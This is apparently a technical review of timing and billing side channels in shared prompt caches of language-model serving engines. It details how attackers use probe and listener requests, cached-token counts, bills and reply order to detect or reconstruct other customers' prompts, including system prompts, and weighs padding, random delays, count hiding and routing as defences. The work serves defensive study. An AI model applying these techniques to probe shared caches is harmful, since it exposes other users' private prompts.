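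Changing the traffic made little difference. With a traffic record made up mostly of short API calls, the advantage was again 0.980 to 1.000. DeepSeek-V2-Lite is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends different tokens through different parts of the network. On that model, the advantage was 0.948 to 1.000 at loads up to half of capacity.

The researchers also placed an encrypting proxy in front of the server and moved the attacker to another machine in the same cluster. The attacker's advantage for texts of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens fell only to between 0.882 and 0.975, but the false-alarm rate rose from 0.13% to between 2.5% and 2.9%. If one candidate in 100 is cached, at most about a quarter of positive answers are right at the 2.9% rate.

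In one experiment with a realistic application, a victim asked questions through LlamaIndex, a popular tool that finds relevant passages in a document collection and adds them to the prompt. The collection held 429 passages from 48 Wikipedia articles. The attacker had to identify which of four candidate passages the tool had retrieved first, which reveals roughly what the victim asked about. The attacker chose correctly in 97% of cases on an idle server, 95% at a quarter of capacity and 85% at half, compared with 25% for guessing. However, the researchers told the attacker when the victim was asking, which is an unusual advantage.

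### Several servers and larger models

Sun and Xiao repeated the test on services with several copies of a model. They compared cache-aware routing, which favours the copy that has already cached a request's opening, with round-robin routing, which sends requests to each copy in turn, regardless of cache contents. They also ran tests with a faster GPU, the NVIDIA H100, and with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model spread over two GPUs.

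| Setting | Text length (tokens) | Advantage at a quarter of capacity | Advantage at half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, cache-aware | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Two copies, cache-aware | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Four copies, cache-aware | 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Four copies, cache-aware | 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Two copies, round-robin, one probe | 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Four copies, round-robin, one probe | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
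| One H100 | 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 70-billion-parameter model | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

Cache-aware routing helps the attacker as well as honest customers, because it sends the probe to the copy that holds the victim's text. The listeners still have to reach that copy. In these tests, the attacker gave their own requests openings that nobody else had, and used those to work out which requests reached the same copy.

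### When the reading fails

Short texts are hard to detect on a busy server. The listeners have to be several times shorter than the cached text to show how far a step boundary has moved, and there must be enough of them to fill the steps. Sun and Xiao calculate that their listeners on the L40S could reliably detect cache hits of about 144 tokens or more. Other listener lengths might lower that to about 34 tokens, but no further. Single 16-token blocks were detectable only on an idle server.

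A larger token budget raises this minimum. On an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, where vLLM's default budget is 8,192 tokens instead of 2,048, the advantage for 1,024-token texts was only 0.14 to 0.45. Longer texts remained readable, with an advantage of 0.75 to 0.93 at 4,096 and 16,384 tokens. vLLM already recommends budgets above 8,192 for throughput, especially for smaller models on large GPUs, so some operators will have this partial protection without planning it. A larger budget also slows streaming for customers whose replies share steps with more prefill.

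Eviction also defeats the attack. If the engine has removed the victim's text from the cache, the probe misses in both worlds, so the listeners have nothing to detect. Eviction was the main problem for the attack at three-quarters of capacity, where the advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98. The advantage was lowest when the cache was nearly full and the engine had evicted the text in 26% to 32% of hit-world trials.

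The attacker's own requests can also overload the engine and push the victim's text out of the cache, which happened in 37% to 54% of trials with the 70-billion-parameter model at half of capacity. SGLang ran short of memory at a load that vLLM could handle, and the probe found the text only 3% to 17% of the time. A provider can't count on this for protection, because a service that promises to keep cached prompts for a fixed period removes the obstacle.

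Round-robin routing protects customers because a probe may miss the copy holding the victim's text. With *N* copies, a single probe has a 1/*N* chance of reaching it. An honest customer who sends the same text has the same chance, so the expected saving from one reuse shrinks by a factor of *N*. An attacker whose probes reached every copy recovered an advantage of 0.34 to 0.84.

The reading also depends on when requests arrive. If another customer's request joins the queue among the listeners, it adds work that can look like a miss. This happened mostly when the extra request was about as long as the cached text. For 1,024-token texts, the attacker misread 24 of 44 interruptions by requests in the risky range of lengths, but only 3 of 180 by requests outside it. When two front-end processes fed one engine, the attacker's own requests arrived out of order and the advantage fell to 0.38, but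 changing the spacing brought it back to 0.93.

All these results concern membership tests. Sun and Xiao did not try to reconstruct an unknown prompt piece by piece, and their analysis does not cover such reconstruction under load. They also ran everything on their own servers and did not measure the effect of a long internet route that reorders requests. A commercial service's budgets, routing and retention could make the attack easier or harder.

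### What listeners do to padding

The simplest proposal is to delay hits until they look like misses. Sun and Xiao found no implementation of it, so they evaluated an ideal version that might be impossible to build. In this version, everything about the probe's reply has exactly the same distribution as in a miss, and the engine schedules its work as usual.

Listeners still detected the hit with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang. The researchers did not need a separate attack for this test because their listeners had never used the probe's reply. Padding that reply perfectly would therefore leave every result above unchanged. For a 1,024-token text on a half-loaded server, padding would remove a signal that gives an advantage of at most 0.19 and leave one that gives at least 0.98.

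In the earlier queue example, a gateway can hold the probe's reply after a cache hit until 300 ms, when it would have started after a miss. A, B and C still start their replies 150 ms early, because the engine finished the probe early.

The provider could pad A, B and C as well. Suppose it releases nothing before 500 ms. The probe, A and B then start at 500 ms in both worlds. C is ready after 450 ms in the hit world and 600 ms in the miss world, so it starts at 500 or 600 ms and still reveals the hit. The release time has to be at least 600 ms to hide the difference. Sun and Xiao prove more generally that if a release time doesn't depend on the hit and can fall before a listener would have been ready after a miss, some advantage remains.

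Fonseca and colleagues' fixed bins have the same problem, even though they apply to every reply. A listener's reply that would fall just after the edge of a bin if the cache misses can fall just before it if the cache hits.

In the small-hit experiments, the probe's own reply came 1.4 to 4.4 ms earlier after a miss than after a hit. The researchers did not find the cause. This is a further problem for defences that can only add delay, because to make a hit look like a miss, a gateway would have had to send the reply before it was ready.

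### Would Mirage stop the listeners?

Sun and Xiao did not test Mirage. Yan and Zhang tested the timing of a probe's own reply and the order in which a batch of probes came back, but they did not measure unrelated requests queued behind a probe. We can therefore only infer whether Mirage stops listeners, but three features of its design suggest that it does not.

Mirage leaves the engine's scheduling alone and delays only finished tokens. Yan and Zhang present this as a strength, and it is why Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many requests as separate caches did in one of their tests. But it also means that a cache hit still moves the rest of the queue forward.

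Mirage also decides whether to pad a request based on the request's own opening, and it never pads text it classes as public. A listener needs no sensitive text, so Mirage could class it as public and leave it unpadded, even while padding the probe.

Finally, Mirage keeps a separate risk score for each signed-in user, so honest users of the same document do not trigger padding for one another, and suspicious behaviour by one account does not lead Mirage to pad unrelated requests from another.

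A provider could configure Mirage more strictly, so that it treats the whole service as sensitive and pads from the first request. Mirage could then delay listeners too. But short prompts get early release times, so a listener with a short prompt at the back of a long queue could easily finish after its release time. It would then get no padding, and its timing would still reflect the hit. How often this happened would depend on how quickly Mirage's record of recent misses caught up with the growing queue.

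The inference is less certain because the experiments scheduled requests differently. Yan and Zhang ran SGLang with an optional setting that serves requests with the longest cached opening first, and in their main tests the engine handled one request at a time. Sun and Xiao's proof assumes that requests are served in order of arrival, and their SGLang tests used that order too. An operator considering Mirage could settle the question on a test server by placing unrelated requests behind a padded probe and comparing their timings with and without the probed text in the cache.

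## How large must random delays be?

Padding a probe's reply does not affect the listeners behind it. Adding a random delay to every reply, including the listeners', is easier because the provider doesn't have to work out which requests hit the cache or how long a miss would have taken. Zheng and colleagues suggested this defence but did not test it. If the delays are large enough, some hits arrive later than some misses, so a single fast reply is only weak evidence of a hit.

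However, adding a random delay from the same distribution to every reply leaves the average gap between hits and misses unchanged, because both are delayed by the same amount on average. The noise only scatters individual readings around those averages. How well it protects customers depends on the size of the scatter compared with the gap, and on how many readings an attacker can collect.

### One noisy reading

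*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) measures the signal as the difference between the average miss and hit times, divided by their spread. A value near zero means that hits and misses overlap heavily. If the noise follows a bell curve, also called a Gaussian distribution, the same ratio gives the best advantage an attacker can get from one reading:

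advantage = 2Φ(*g* / 2σ) − 1

Here *g* is the gap between the average reply times for a hit and a miss, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ(*x*) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *x*. The attacker gets this advantage by answering "cached" whenever a reply arrives before the midpoint between the two averages.

In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) tested noise with a standard deviation of 20 ms. The noise was part of KVGov, a set of shared-cache controls that relies mainly on a separate salt for each customer. In Addagada's simulation, a hit takes 5 ms and a miss 50 ms, a gap of 45 ms. Φ(45/40) is 0.87, so an attacker with one noisy reading per text would classify 87% of texts correctly, an advantage of 0.74.

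Yet Addagada reports that this noise cut the success rate of a simulated attack from 100% to at most 0.5%. The difference comes from the definition of success. The simulated attacker times a list of candidate prompts and compares the times with the victim's. The attack counts as successful only if the correlation between the two sets of times reaches 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match.

With this much noise, an attacker will almost never reach 0.85 on a long list. Suppose half the candidates are cached, which gives the strongest correlation. Hits and misses then contribute a standard deviation of 22.5 ms to the attacker's times, and the noise contributes 20 ms. The correlation between these times and a noise-free list is 22.5 / √(22.5² + 20²), or about 0.75. The attack fails the test even though the attacker can tell, with few mistakes, which prompts are in the cache.

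A second simulated attack still succeeded every time with the noise on. That result doesn't show whether noise works either, because success in the simulation depended only on whether the attack's text matched a cached one, not on timings. The real attack, by Zheng and colleagues, has to infer cache hits from response times.

The simulated gap was also small. Addagada measured a TTFT of 149.6 ms for a miss and 32.8 ms for a hit on an NVIDIA A100 GPU with 2,119 shared tokens. With this gap of 117 ms, noise of 20 ms leaves an advantage of 0.997 if nothing else affects the measured time. For 1,447 shared tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 ms, and the same noise leaves an advantage of 0.90.

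Half of all draws from a bell curve centred on zero are negative, and a real server also cannot add a negative delay. To apply noise with a standard deviation of 20 ms, a provider would have to add a constant delay of about 40 ms, so that only one draw in 44 fell below zero. Customers would have to wait for the constant delay too, even though it does not help hide timing differences.

### Fuzzy time

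Operating-system designers tried random timing more than 30 years ago, and they too judged it by a single attack. Hu (1992) describes fuzzy time, a set of techniques that added noise to every clock available to a program. Digital Equipment Corporation built it into the VAX security kernel, which ran several virtual machines on one computer. The aim was to stop a malicious program with access to secret data from slowing down shared hardware as a signal to another program.

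Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* describes a kernel that held back every event a program could use as a clock, such as a timer interrupt or the completion of a disk operation, until the next tick of a random clock. The ticks came 20 ms apart on average, so the receiving program could read about 50 signals per second, down from 1,000 or more. Each processor had its own random clock, so the sender could not tell when the receiver's ticks fell.

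Hu estimated that less than ten bits per second could still get through. The team had written one pair of signalling programs and measured how fast they could signal. Gray points out that such a test gives only a lower limit on the leak, since a better pair might be faster. Hu's team believed calculating the true maximum was intractable, and Gray tried to calculate it and failed. Addagada's 0.5% has the same weakness, because it measures how one attack performs under one scoring rule.

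Gray also notes that the VAX team had to lower the quality of its random numbers to generate enough of them. Anyone who can predict a delay can subtract it from the measured time, so a provider that delays every reply would need a generator whose output its customers cannot predict.

The VAX designers had an easier task in one respect, because they controlled every clock the receiving program could read. A language model's customers have accurate clocks of their own, so the provider can only randomize when it sends each reply.

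### What averaging does to the noise

When an attacker averages several readings, the random errors partly cancel. The average of *n* independent readings has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, so four readings halve the noise and 100 reduce it to a tenth, while the gap stays the same. In Addagada's simulated setting, averaging four readings would raise the attacker's advantage from 0.74 to 0.98.

A provider could respond by adding more noise. With a gap of 45 ms, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 179 ms to reduce the advantage of a single reading to 0.1. An attacker who averages 100 readings would then bring the advantage back up to 0.79.

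Cryptographers had met this problem by the mid-1990s. Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that carefully timing private-key operations could reveal the key. In an extended abstract that Trei (1995) quoted in a mailing-list post, Kocher warned that random delays do not completely solve the problem, because attackers can collect more measurements. One timing difference in the abstract was only about 17 microseconds, and Kocher expected attackers to detect it by combining many timings. But Kocher accepted that enough noise can make an attack infeasible.

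Random padding offers little protection against BREACH, an attack on compressed web pages. Compression shortens repeated text, so a page that contains both a secret and text supplied by the attacker gets slightly shorter when the two match. Gluck, Harris and Prado (2013), in *BREACH*, concluded that adding a random amount of junk data to each page would slow the attack "only slightly", because an attacker can repeat each request and average the lengths.

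Kocher's concession matters for prompt caches because doubling the noise roughly doubles the delay for customers but quadruples the number of readings an attacker needs. Self-caching also prevents the simple repetition that worked against web pages.

Song and colleagues show how much repetition can help an attacker who gets around self-caching. They used SGLang with a 70-billion-parameter model and no added delays, only the natural noise of the GPU and the system. When they used one reading to tell whether a single further token was cached, the true-positive rate was 0.88 and the false-alarm rate was 0.10, an advantage of 0.78. When they took ten readings and answered "cached" only if more than five indicated a hit, the rates improved to 0.99 and 0.003, an advantage of 0.987.

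In their full attack, they cleared the cache in about five seconds with 15 unrelated requests of about 200 tokens each. They could then restore the victim's text, an application's system prompt, by using the chatbot again. An attacker can't make another customer repeat a private question, so a large random delay on the reply to the one clean probe might seem enough.

### Many readings from one probe

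An attacker can use several listeners to get around the limit of one clean probe. Each listener gets its own random delay, so 16 listeners give the attacker 16 readings of a single cache lookup.

The provider would also have to add a single random delay to each streamed reply, rather than a separate one to each token. With separate delays, if tokens normally arrive at a steady pace, the attacker can fit a line through the jittered arrival times and estimate when the reply would have started. One long reply to the probe would then supply many readings. A single delay prevents this but does nothing about the listeners.

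Sun and Xiao calculate how much delay it takes to hide a hit from listeners. In their analysis, the attacker places *k* listeners in the engine step before the probe's and another *k* in the step after it. The gap between the times the two groups are ready is longer after a miss than after a hit, by an amount *s* that they call the shift. Comparing the two groups cancels any delay they share, such as a slow network or a queue that built up before the burst.

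For Gaussian delays, the attacker compares the average arrival times of the two groups:

advantage ≥ 2Φ( *s* / (2√(σ<sub>e</sub>² + 2σ²/*k*)) ) − 1

Here σ is the standard deviation of the delay added to each reply, and σ<sub>e</sub> is the standard deviation of the engine's own noise in the duration of the two steps. The delays add a variance of σ²/*k* to each group's average, and so 2σ²/*k* to the difference between the two averages. Adding listeners shrinks this term but not σ<sub>e</sub>, because all listeners in a group share the same engine steps.

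In Sun and Xiao's tests on an NVIDIA L40S GPU, a full step lasted 156 ms. For a shift of that length, with one listener on each side, KVGov's 20 ms of noise and negligible engine noise, the formula gives 2Φ(156/56.6) − 1, or 0.994. Addagada chose KVGov's delay for a gap of 45 ms between one hit and one miss, so it is far too small for a shift of a full step.

The same formula gives the noise needed to limit this attacker's advantage to 0.1. Φ must equal 0.55, so the expression inside the brackets must be about 0.126. With a shift of 69 ms, eight listeners on each side and no engine noise, σ/2 must be at least 69 / (2 × 0.126), or about 275 ms, which makes the standard deviation of the delay about 550 ms. Since delays cannot be negative, the average delay would have to be around 1.1 seconds to keep nearly all draws above zero.

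A provider might prefer exponential delays, which are never negative. Most are short and a few are very long. For these, Sun and Xiao's attacker ignores the averages and compares the earliest reply in each group:

advantage ≥ 1 − e<sup>−*ks*/(2μ)</sup>

Here μ is the mean delay, and the formula again assumes negligible engine noise. With eight listeners, the shortest of the eight delays averages only μ/8, so at least one reply in each group usually arrives with little added delay. If the mean delay is one second, the shortest delay in each group averages 125 ms, and the advantage for the 69 ms shift is still at least 0.24.

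The table gives the smallest delays that could limit the advantage to 0.1 against eight listeners on each side. The shifts are averages from Sun and Xiao's measurements on an idle vLLM server.

| Cached text | Shift | Gaussian delay, standard deviation | Exponential delay, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 10 ms | 0.08 s | 0.39 s |
| 1,024 tokens | 69 ms | 0.55 s | 2.6 s |
| 16 tokens, listeners sized to fill steps | 144 ms | 1.1 s | 5.5 s |
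| 4,096 tokens | 312 ms | 2.5 s | 11.8 s |

These are minimums, because they assume the attacker reads the listeners in only one way. A better statistic would force the provider to add more delay. The delay needed also depends on the number of listeners, which is limited by how many requests the attacker's accounts can send in one burst. If the burst is four times as large, the Gaussian delay has to double and the exponential delay has to quadruple.

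### Delays replayed on real timings

Sun and Xiao also added random delays to the timings they had recorded on the idle server, with an independent exponential delay for each reply. Their attacker averaged the listeners' arrival times. For all four kinds of hit in the table, the advantage fell to 0.1 only when the mean delay was 9 to 16 times the shift. That meant a mean delay of 0.15 seconds per reply for the smallest shift and 4.9 seconds for the largest.

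An attacker who uses the earliest replies is harder to stop, since by the formula the random delays must be 38 times the shift. A provider cannot control which method an attacker uses, so it has to plan for this one. It also has to plan for large shifts, because customers may send long prompts and the attacker may test for any of them.

These delays are much longer than the time the cache saves, which is 68 ms for a hit on 1,024 tokens. Hiding such a hit from the averaging attacker would add a mean delay of roughly 0.6 to 1.1 seconds to every reply, including those that reused nothing, because any request might come from a listener. Exponential delays also vary widely, so one reply in 20 would be delayed by at least three times the mean, or about two seconds even at the lower end of that range. Customers would get faster replies from a service with no prompt cache.

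When Sun and Xiao replayed KVGov's 20 ms of Gaussian noise on the same records, the attacker's advantage stayed between 0.986 and 0.989 for hits of 1,024 tokens or more, and for 16-token hits with listeners sized to fill steps. Only the 256-token hit became harder to detect, with an advantage of 0.67. That hit shifts the timing by 10 ms, half the standard deviation of the noise, so a single listener would give an advantage of only 0.20. Averaging 16 listeners reduces the standard deviation to 5 ms, and the formula for a single reading then predicts 0.68, close to the measured 0.67.

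The researchers repeated this test with recordings from a busy server, where the attacker counts engine steps instead of comparing arrival times. At first the random delays seemed to help, as the attacker's advantage dropped to between 0.41 and 0.95. The researchers' usual method of counting steps recognises a new step by the pause between groups of replies, and the delays filled those pauses.

But full steps follow one another at a regular interval, which the attacker can work out from the same replies. Sun and Xiao used this interval to assign each listener to its most likely step, which raised the advantage to between 0.987 and 1.000 at loads up to half of capacity. With steps of about 156 ms, a delay must differ from the average by more than 78 ms to put a reply nearer to the wrong step. That is almost four standard deviations, so only about one reply in 10,000 is delayed that unusually.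 An operator who tested the noise only against the first method would have greatly overestimated its protection.

### Delays that move together

These figures assume that the provider draws each reply's delay independently. Averaging works less well when neighbouring replies get similar delays, because their errors no longer cancel. If every reply in a burst gets the same delay, averaging removes none of it. But the attacker can then compare the listeners before and after the probe. If both groups arrive 500 ms late, the difference between them is unchanged. To hide a hit, the delay has to change between the two groups and affect all the replies behind the probe together, as a real miss would.

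Sun and Xiao have a partial result for correlated delays. It covers Gaussian delays whose statistical pattern stays the same over time, on an engine with negligible noise of its own. To keep the advantage below 0.1, their standard deviation must be at least

σ ≥ log<sub>2</sub>(2*k*) × *s* / (8π × 0.126)

For a shift of 69 ms and eight listeners on each side, the formula gives a lower bound of about 87 ms for correlated delays, compared with 550 ms for independent delays. With 64 listeners on each side, the bound rises only to about 150 ms. The formula rules out smaller delays but does not show that 87 ms is enough. Correlated delays might work at much smaller sizes than independent ones, or the bound might be low because the attack used in the proof is weak against them.

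The provider could still use other delay patterns, such as a jump that delays every later reply by the same amount. Such a jump could look like a cache miss, and the attacker could not average it away by adding listeners, but it would still have to be large. If the jump between the two groups were equally likely to take any value in a range of width *W*, comparing the groups would give an advantage of *s*/*W*. For a shift *s* of 69 ms, cutting this advantage to 0.1 takes a range of 690 ms. The provider would also need jumps of this size often enough to cover every possible position in the queue, because it does not know where an attacker will put the probe.

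## Does it help to hide cached-token counts, prices and response order?

Delaying a reply achieves little if the reply also includes the number of tokens that came from the cache. Many providers return this number with every reply and charge less for cached tokens. Some schedulers also serve requests in an order that depends on what is cached. An attacker can observe the count, the price and the order without timing anything.

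### What providers report and charge

OpenAI attaches a usage record to each reply. The record's `cached_tokens` field gives the number of input tokens charged as cache reads, and `cache_write_tokens` gives the number charged as cache writes. On GPT-5.6 and later models, a read costs 10% of the ordinary input price, or 5% on four of the newest models. A write costs 125% or 250%, depending on how long the customer wants the entry to last.

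Anthropic's equivalent fields are `cache_read_input_tokens` and `cache_creation_input_tokens`, according to Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a third-party guide. Anthropic charges 10% of the input price for cache reads on most models, 5% on Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.2. Cache writes cost 125% of the input price for a five-minute entry and 200% for a one-hour entry.

If a service removed only the read count, an attacker could still detect a hit from the write count, because a miss normally produces a write and a full hit does not. On Anthropic's service, the tokens read, the tokens written and the remaining input tokens add up to the length of the prompt, so an attacker who knows that length can also work out the missing count by subtraction.

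Sun and colleagues list account balances, headers and quotas as other signals of a cache hit. Anthropic does not count cache reads towards its input-token limit, so a hit uses less of a customer's allowance than a miss. OpenAI counts cached tokens in full, which avoids this leak.

Both companies separate the caches of unrelated organisations, so these signals matter mainly to people who share one account, such as the customers of a relay.

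### Reading a hit from the bill

Suppose a relay removes all cache counts but passes on Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5.5. An attacker sends a probe with 4,800 tokens of candidate text and a new 200-token question, and limits the reply to one token.

| Item | Price per million tokens | Miss | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate text, 4,800 tokens | $5.00 to write, $0.20 to read | $0.02400 | $0.00096 |
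| Fresh question, 200 tokens | $4.00 | $0.00080 | $0.00080 |
| Reply, 1 token | $20.00 | $0.00002 | $0.00002 |
| Total | | $0.02482 | $0.00178 |

The miss costs about 14 times as much as the hit. The attacker can also work out the length of a partial match, because reading tokens from the cache instead of writing them saves $4.80 per million. A charge of $0.00946 is $0.01536 below the price of a miss, so 3,200 tokens came from the cache.

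Showing only a daily total would not help much. An attacker could send one probe per account per day, or choose the lengths of several probes so that they could work out from the total which ones hit the cache. With probes of 1,500, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, every combination of full hits and misses gives a different total.

### What the audits would have found without the counts

In CacheProbe, Fahey used both response times and the `cached_tokens` field to look for cache sharing. The table shows what one OpenRouter account could learn about another's prompts, based on 250 pairs of requests per provider.

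| Provider behind OpenRouter | Average miss | Average attempted hit | Timing test (*p*) | Requests reporting a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | 396 ms | 365 ms | 0.0017 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 428 ms | 386 ms | 4 × 10<sup>−15</sup> | No count reported |
| OpenAI | 574 ms | 858 ms | 0.61 | 4.8% |

Fahey required a *p*-value below 10<sup>−8</sup> before treating a timing difference as evidence of caching. By that standard, only the sharing on Fireworks would have been detectable without the cached-token counts. The Groq timings suggest a difference that a larger sample might have confirmed. On OpenAI, only about 12 of the 250 attempts hit the cache, too few to detect from timings, but the cached-token counts showed each hit.

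Sun and colleagues relied on the counts even more heavily in KeyPooling. When they ran their four-request test through five relay programs connected to OpenAI, the counts were 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0 each time. Their only timings came from non-streamed replies and separated hits from misses little better than chance. They had not run randomised controls for the TTFT. Without the counts, they would have had no reliable evidence of sharing.

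The counts were also precise enough to recover text. In the eight-word reconstruction, the researchers compared the count for each candidate word with the count for a similar prompt the victim had never sent. At the first position, the counts for the three wrong words were 15 tokens below this reference, and the count for the right word was 14 below. The same one-token difference identified the right word at all eight positions.

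No study has measured how much an attacker loses when a provider hides the counts and changes nothing else. The closest evidence is a calculation by Sun and colleagues on rounded counts. They took 192 positions in phrases made from a public list of 2,048 words and assumed the attacker already knew the preceding words. With exact counts, the attacker could identify the right word at every position. Rounding down to a multiple of two reduced that to 96 or 97 positions, and rounding to a multiple of eight reduced it to 16 or 17.

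Rounding is weaker protection if the attacker knows what follows the secret. Suppose a service rounds down to multiples of 128, as OpenAI does on older models, and the attacker knows the first 1,406 tokens of a prompt. Guessing the next token correctly extends the match to 1,407 tokens, but the reported count stays at 1,280. If the attacker also knows the token after that and adds it, the match and the reported count both reach 1,408.

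Rounding does almost nothing against a membership test, where a long candidate gives a count of over a thousand tokens or zero.

Mirage does not address any of this, because Yan and Zhang exclude token-count leakage from their threat model. Their gateway reads each request's cache-hit data to calculate the padding. A service that passed the same data on to customers would undo the protection.

### Choosing what to report and charge

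A provider has to change both the cached-token counts and the prices for text that others wrote, because a customer can detect a cache hit from either the reported count or a discount on the bill.

| Policy | Can a first probe reveal another tenant's text? | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Hide counts, keep the discount | Yes, through the bill | An easy way to check charges |
| Show all hits, charge full price for others' text | Yes, through the count | The discount on others' text |
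| Show and discount only the tenant's own hits | No | The discount on others' text |
| Hide counts, charge one price for all input | No | The reward for reuse and the data needed to improve it |

These answers cover only the usage record and the bill. Under any of the four policies, the reply to a request that hits the cache can still arrive sooner than the reply to one that misses.

The third policy disrupts customers least, because their counts and charges still match and they can still see whether their own prompts are being reused. In the worked bill, a customer sending the 4,800 tokens for the first time would pay $0.02482 even if someone else had already cached them, and the provider would keep the saving.

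OpenAI already offers something similar within an organisation. A developer can give each user a separate `prompt_cache_key`, which separates their cache accounting, and OpenAI says this helps prevent users from probing one another's prompts. According to OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics*, a changed key can produce a reported miss "without a physical cache miss", so the engine may reuse the stored tensors even though the customer sees a miss.

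This also makes audits harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues ran a relay that gave each customer a separate key on OpenAI's service. Reported hits between customers fell from three out of three to none out of three. Separate caches would produce these counts, but so would one shared cache with separate accounting. An auditor would also have to measure response times to tell the two apart.

The provider must also decide when a tenant's own entry expires. Anthropic renews an entry each time anyone uses it. Suppose an attacker caches a text at 12:00 with a five-minute lifetime, another tenant uses it at 12:04, and the attacker sends it again at 12:08. If the service reports a hit, the attacker learns that another tenant used the text in between. To prevent this, the provider would have to calculate each tenant's reported expiry from that tenant's requests alone.

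Hiding all counts would make it much harder for customers to find expensive mistakes. In July 2026, a developer reported in *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, that prompts with the same long opening but different final messages never hit the cache. The usage records showed zero cached tokens and a full cache write on every request. OpenAI's guide now explains that GPT-5.6 by default saves the prompt only up to the end of the latest message, and that developers can mark an earlier point. A developer who missed this would pay 125% of the input price for the opening each time instead of 10%, and without the counts would see only a high bill and slow replies.

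Customers also use the counts to question charges. In *Question about GPT-5.6 API cache read/write token billing*, another forum post, a customer describes a prompt of 4,583 tokens, of which 3,945 were reported as read from the cache and 4,580 as written to it. The two counts add up to far more than the prompt's length, although OpenAI's guide says it charges each token at only one rate. The customer could spot the discrepancy only because both counts were visible.

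A provider that hid the counts could still give customers some help with tuning. OpenAI's diagnostic tool compares a request with an earlier one from the same organisation and gives a reason for a cache miss, such as a changed tool definition. A similar tool limited to each tenant's own requests could explain most misses without revealing anything about other tenants.

Sun and colleagues suggest two further compromises, which they did not test. The provider could cap the reported count at the end of the public part of a prompt, so that it never covers private text. It could also settle charges later for groups of customers, in a way that does not depend on the state of the cache.

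### When the order of replies reveals a match

Some schedulers serve the request with the longest cached match first. Suppose an attacker knows the opening of a prompt and sends 20 requests at once, each with that opening and a different guess for the next token. All 20 match the opening, but the one with the right guess matches one token further. If the requests have to queue, its reply comes back first.

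Sun and Xiao describe two attacks, PromptPeek and OptiLeak, that use this signal. Both surround the candidates with dummy requests. OptiLeak sends 20 dummies before and 20 after each batch of 20 candidates.

The order of replies can reveal a match even when the difference in speed is too small to measure. Yan and Zhang tested existing attacks on an undefended 1.8-billion-parameter model. The timing attack by Song and colleagues recovered 6.2% of its targets, while OptiLeak recovered 67.6% of a different set within 10,000 guesses. OptiLeak recovered 81.8% on the 8-billion-parameter model and 68.8% on the 14-billion-parameter model.

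Mirage hides the response order by holding replies and shuffling them. Its gateway groups all the padded replies that share a sensitive opening, whichever accounts requested them. It waits until no new reply has joined the group for a short time, but limits the total wait so one stalled request cannot block the rest. It then gives each reply its own random delay so they leave in random order. No reply leaves before its padded release time, so the shuffle does not weaken the padding.

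With this defence, OptiLeak recovered nothing on any of the three models, and the 95% upper bound on its success rate was about 0.1%. It also failed on all 120 targets when tested with background traffic and up to 16 requests in progress, though with so few targets the true success rate could be as high as about 2.5%. An attacker can avoid the shuffle by sending candidates one at a time, but then the order of responses reveals nothing.

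The shuffle applies only to requests that Mirage is already padding, so ordinary customers do not wait for it. The shuffle also leaves out listeners, which do not share the sensitive opening.

An operator can remove the order signal more simply by serving requests in order of arrival, the usual default. OptiLeak then has to rely on the probe's TTFT, which padding can hide. But Sun and Xiao's listeners work in that same setting, so this change does not protect the cache from them.

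### Switching off streaming

A service can hide the gaps between tokens from customers by sending each reply only when it is complete. Those gaps alone can reveal a cache hit on an undefended server.

An attacker who asks for a single token can still measure the time to first token (TTFT). Sun and Xiao's listeners work the same way. In their tests with an encrypting proxy, the proxy held some replies until they were complete, and the attacker's advantage was still at least 0.88 at up to half of capacity.

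Honest customers would lose much more. If the first token of a 500-token reply is ready after 300 ms and each later token takes another 30 ms, a customer can start reading after 300 ms with streaming, but only after about 15 seconds without it.

A provider could also refuse to produce very short replies. Fahey found that OpenRouter did not accept a one-token limit for some models, and therefore chose a different OpenAI model. But a longer reply adds roughly the same decoding time to a hit and a miss, so the average gap between them remains, with some extra noise. Customers would also pay for output they do not need, for example when sorting documents with one-token labels.

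## How far do rate limits slow an attacker?

A provider can also leave the timing signal in place and limit how often each customer can measure it, usually by capping the requests or tokens an account may send per minute. Zheng and colleagues list these caps and the limited life of cached text among the practical obstacles to their attack. A cap protects a prompt only if the attacker needs more requests than the cap allows before the prompt leaves the cache.

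### What the published counts include

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PromptPeek, which recovers a prompt from the order of replies. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SpliceLeak, which targets engines that reuse cached document passages anywhere in a prompt, not only at the start. The table compares the request counts for these attacks with those for two others.

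| Attack | Reported requests | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| PromptPeek | 148 to 306 per token | The engine serves the longest cached match first |
| Song and colleagues | 111 to 113 per token | The attacker can make the application send its system prompt again |
| SpliceLeak | 63 per token | The right token is among 21 candidates |
| Sun and Xiao, idle engine | 4 per text | No other traffic |
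| Sun and Xiao, busy engine | 20 to 176 per text | Other requests rarely interrupt the burst |

The PromptPeek range comes from one model, Llama 3 8B. The attack needed 148 requests per token when the attacker knew the prompt's template and wanted the user's input, and 306 when the attacker knew nothing. On Llama 2 13B, the average ranged from 18 to 212 requests per token, depending on the kind of prompt and what the attacker already knew.

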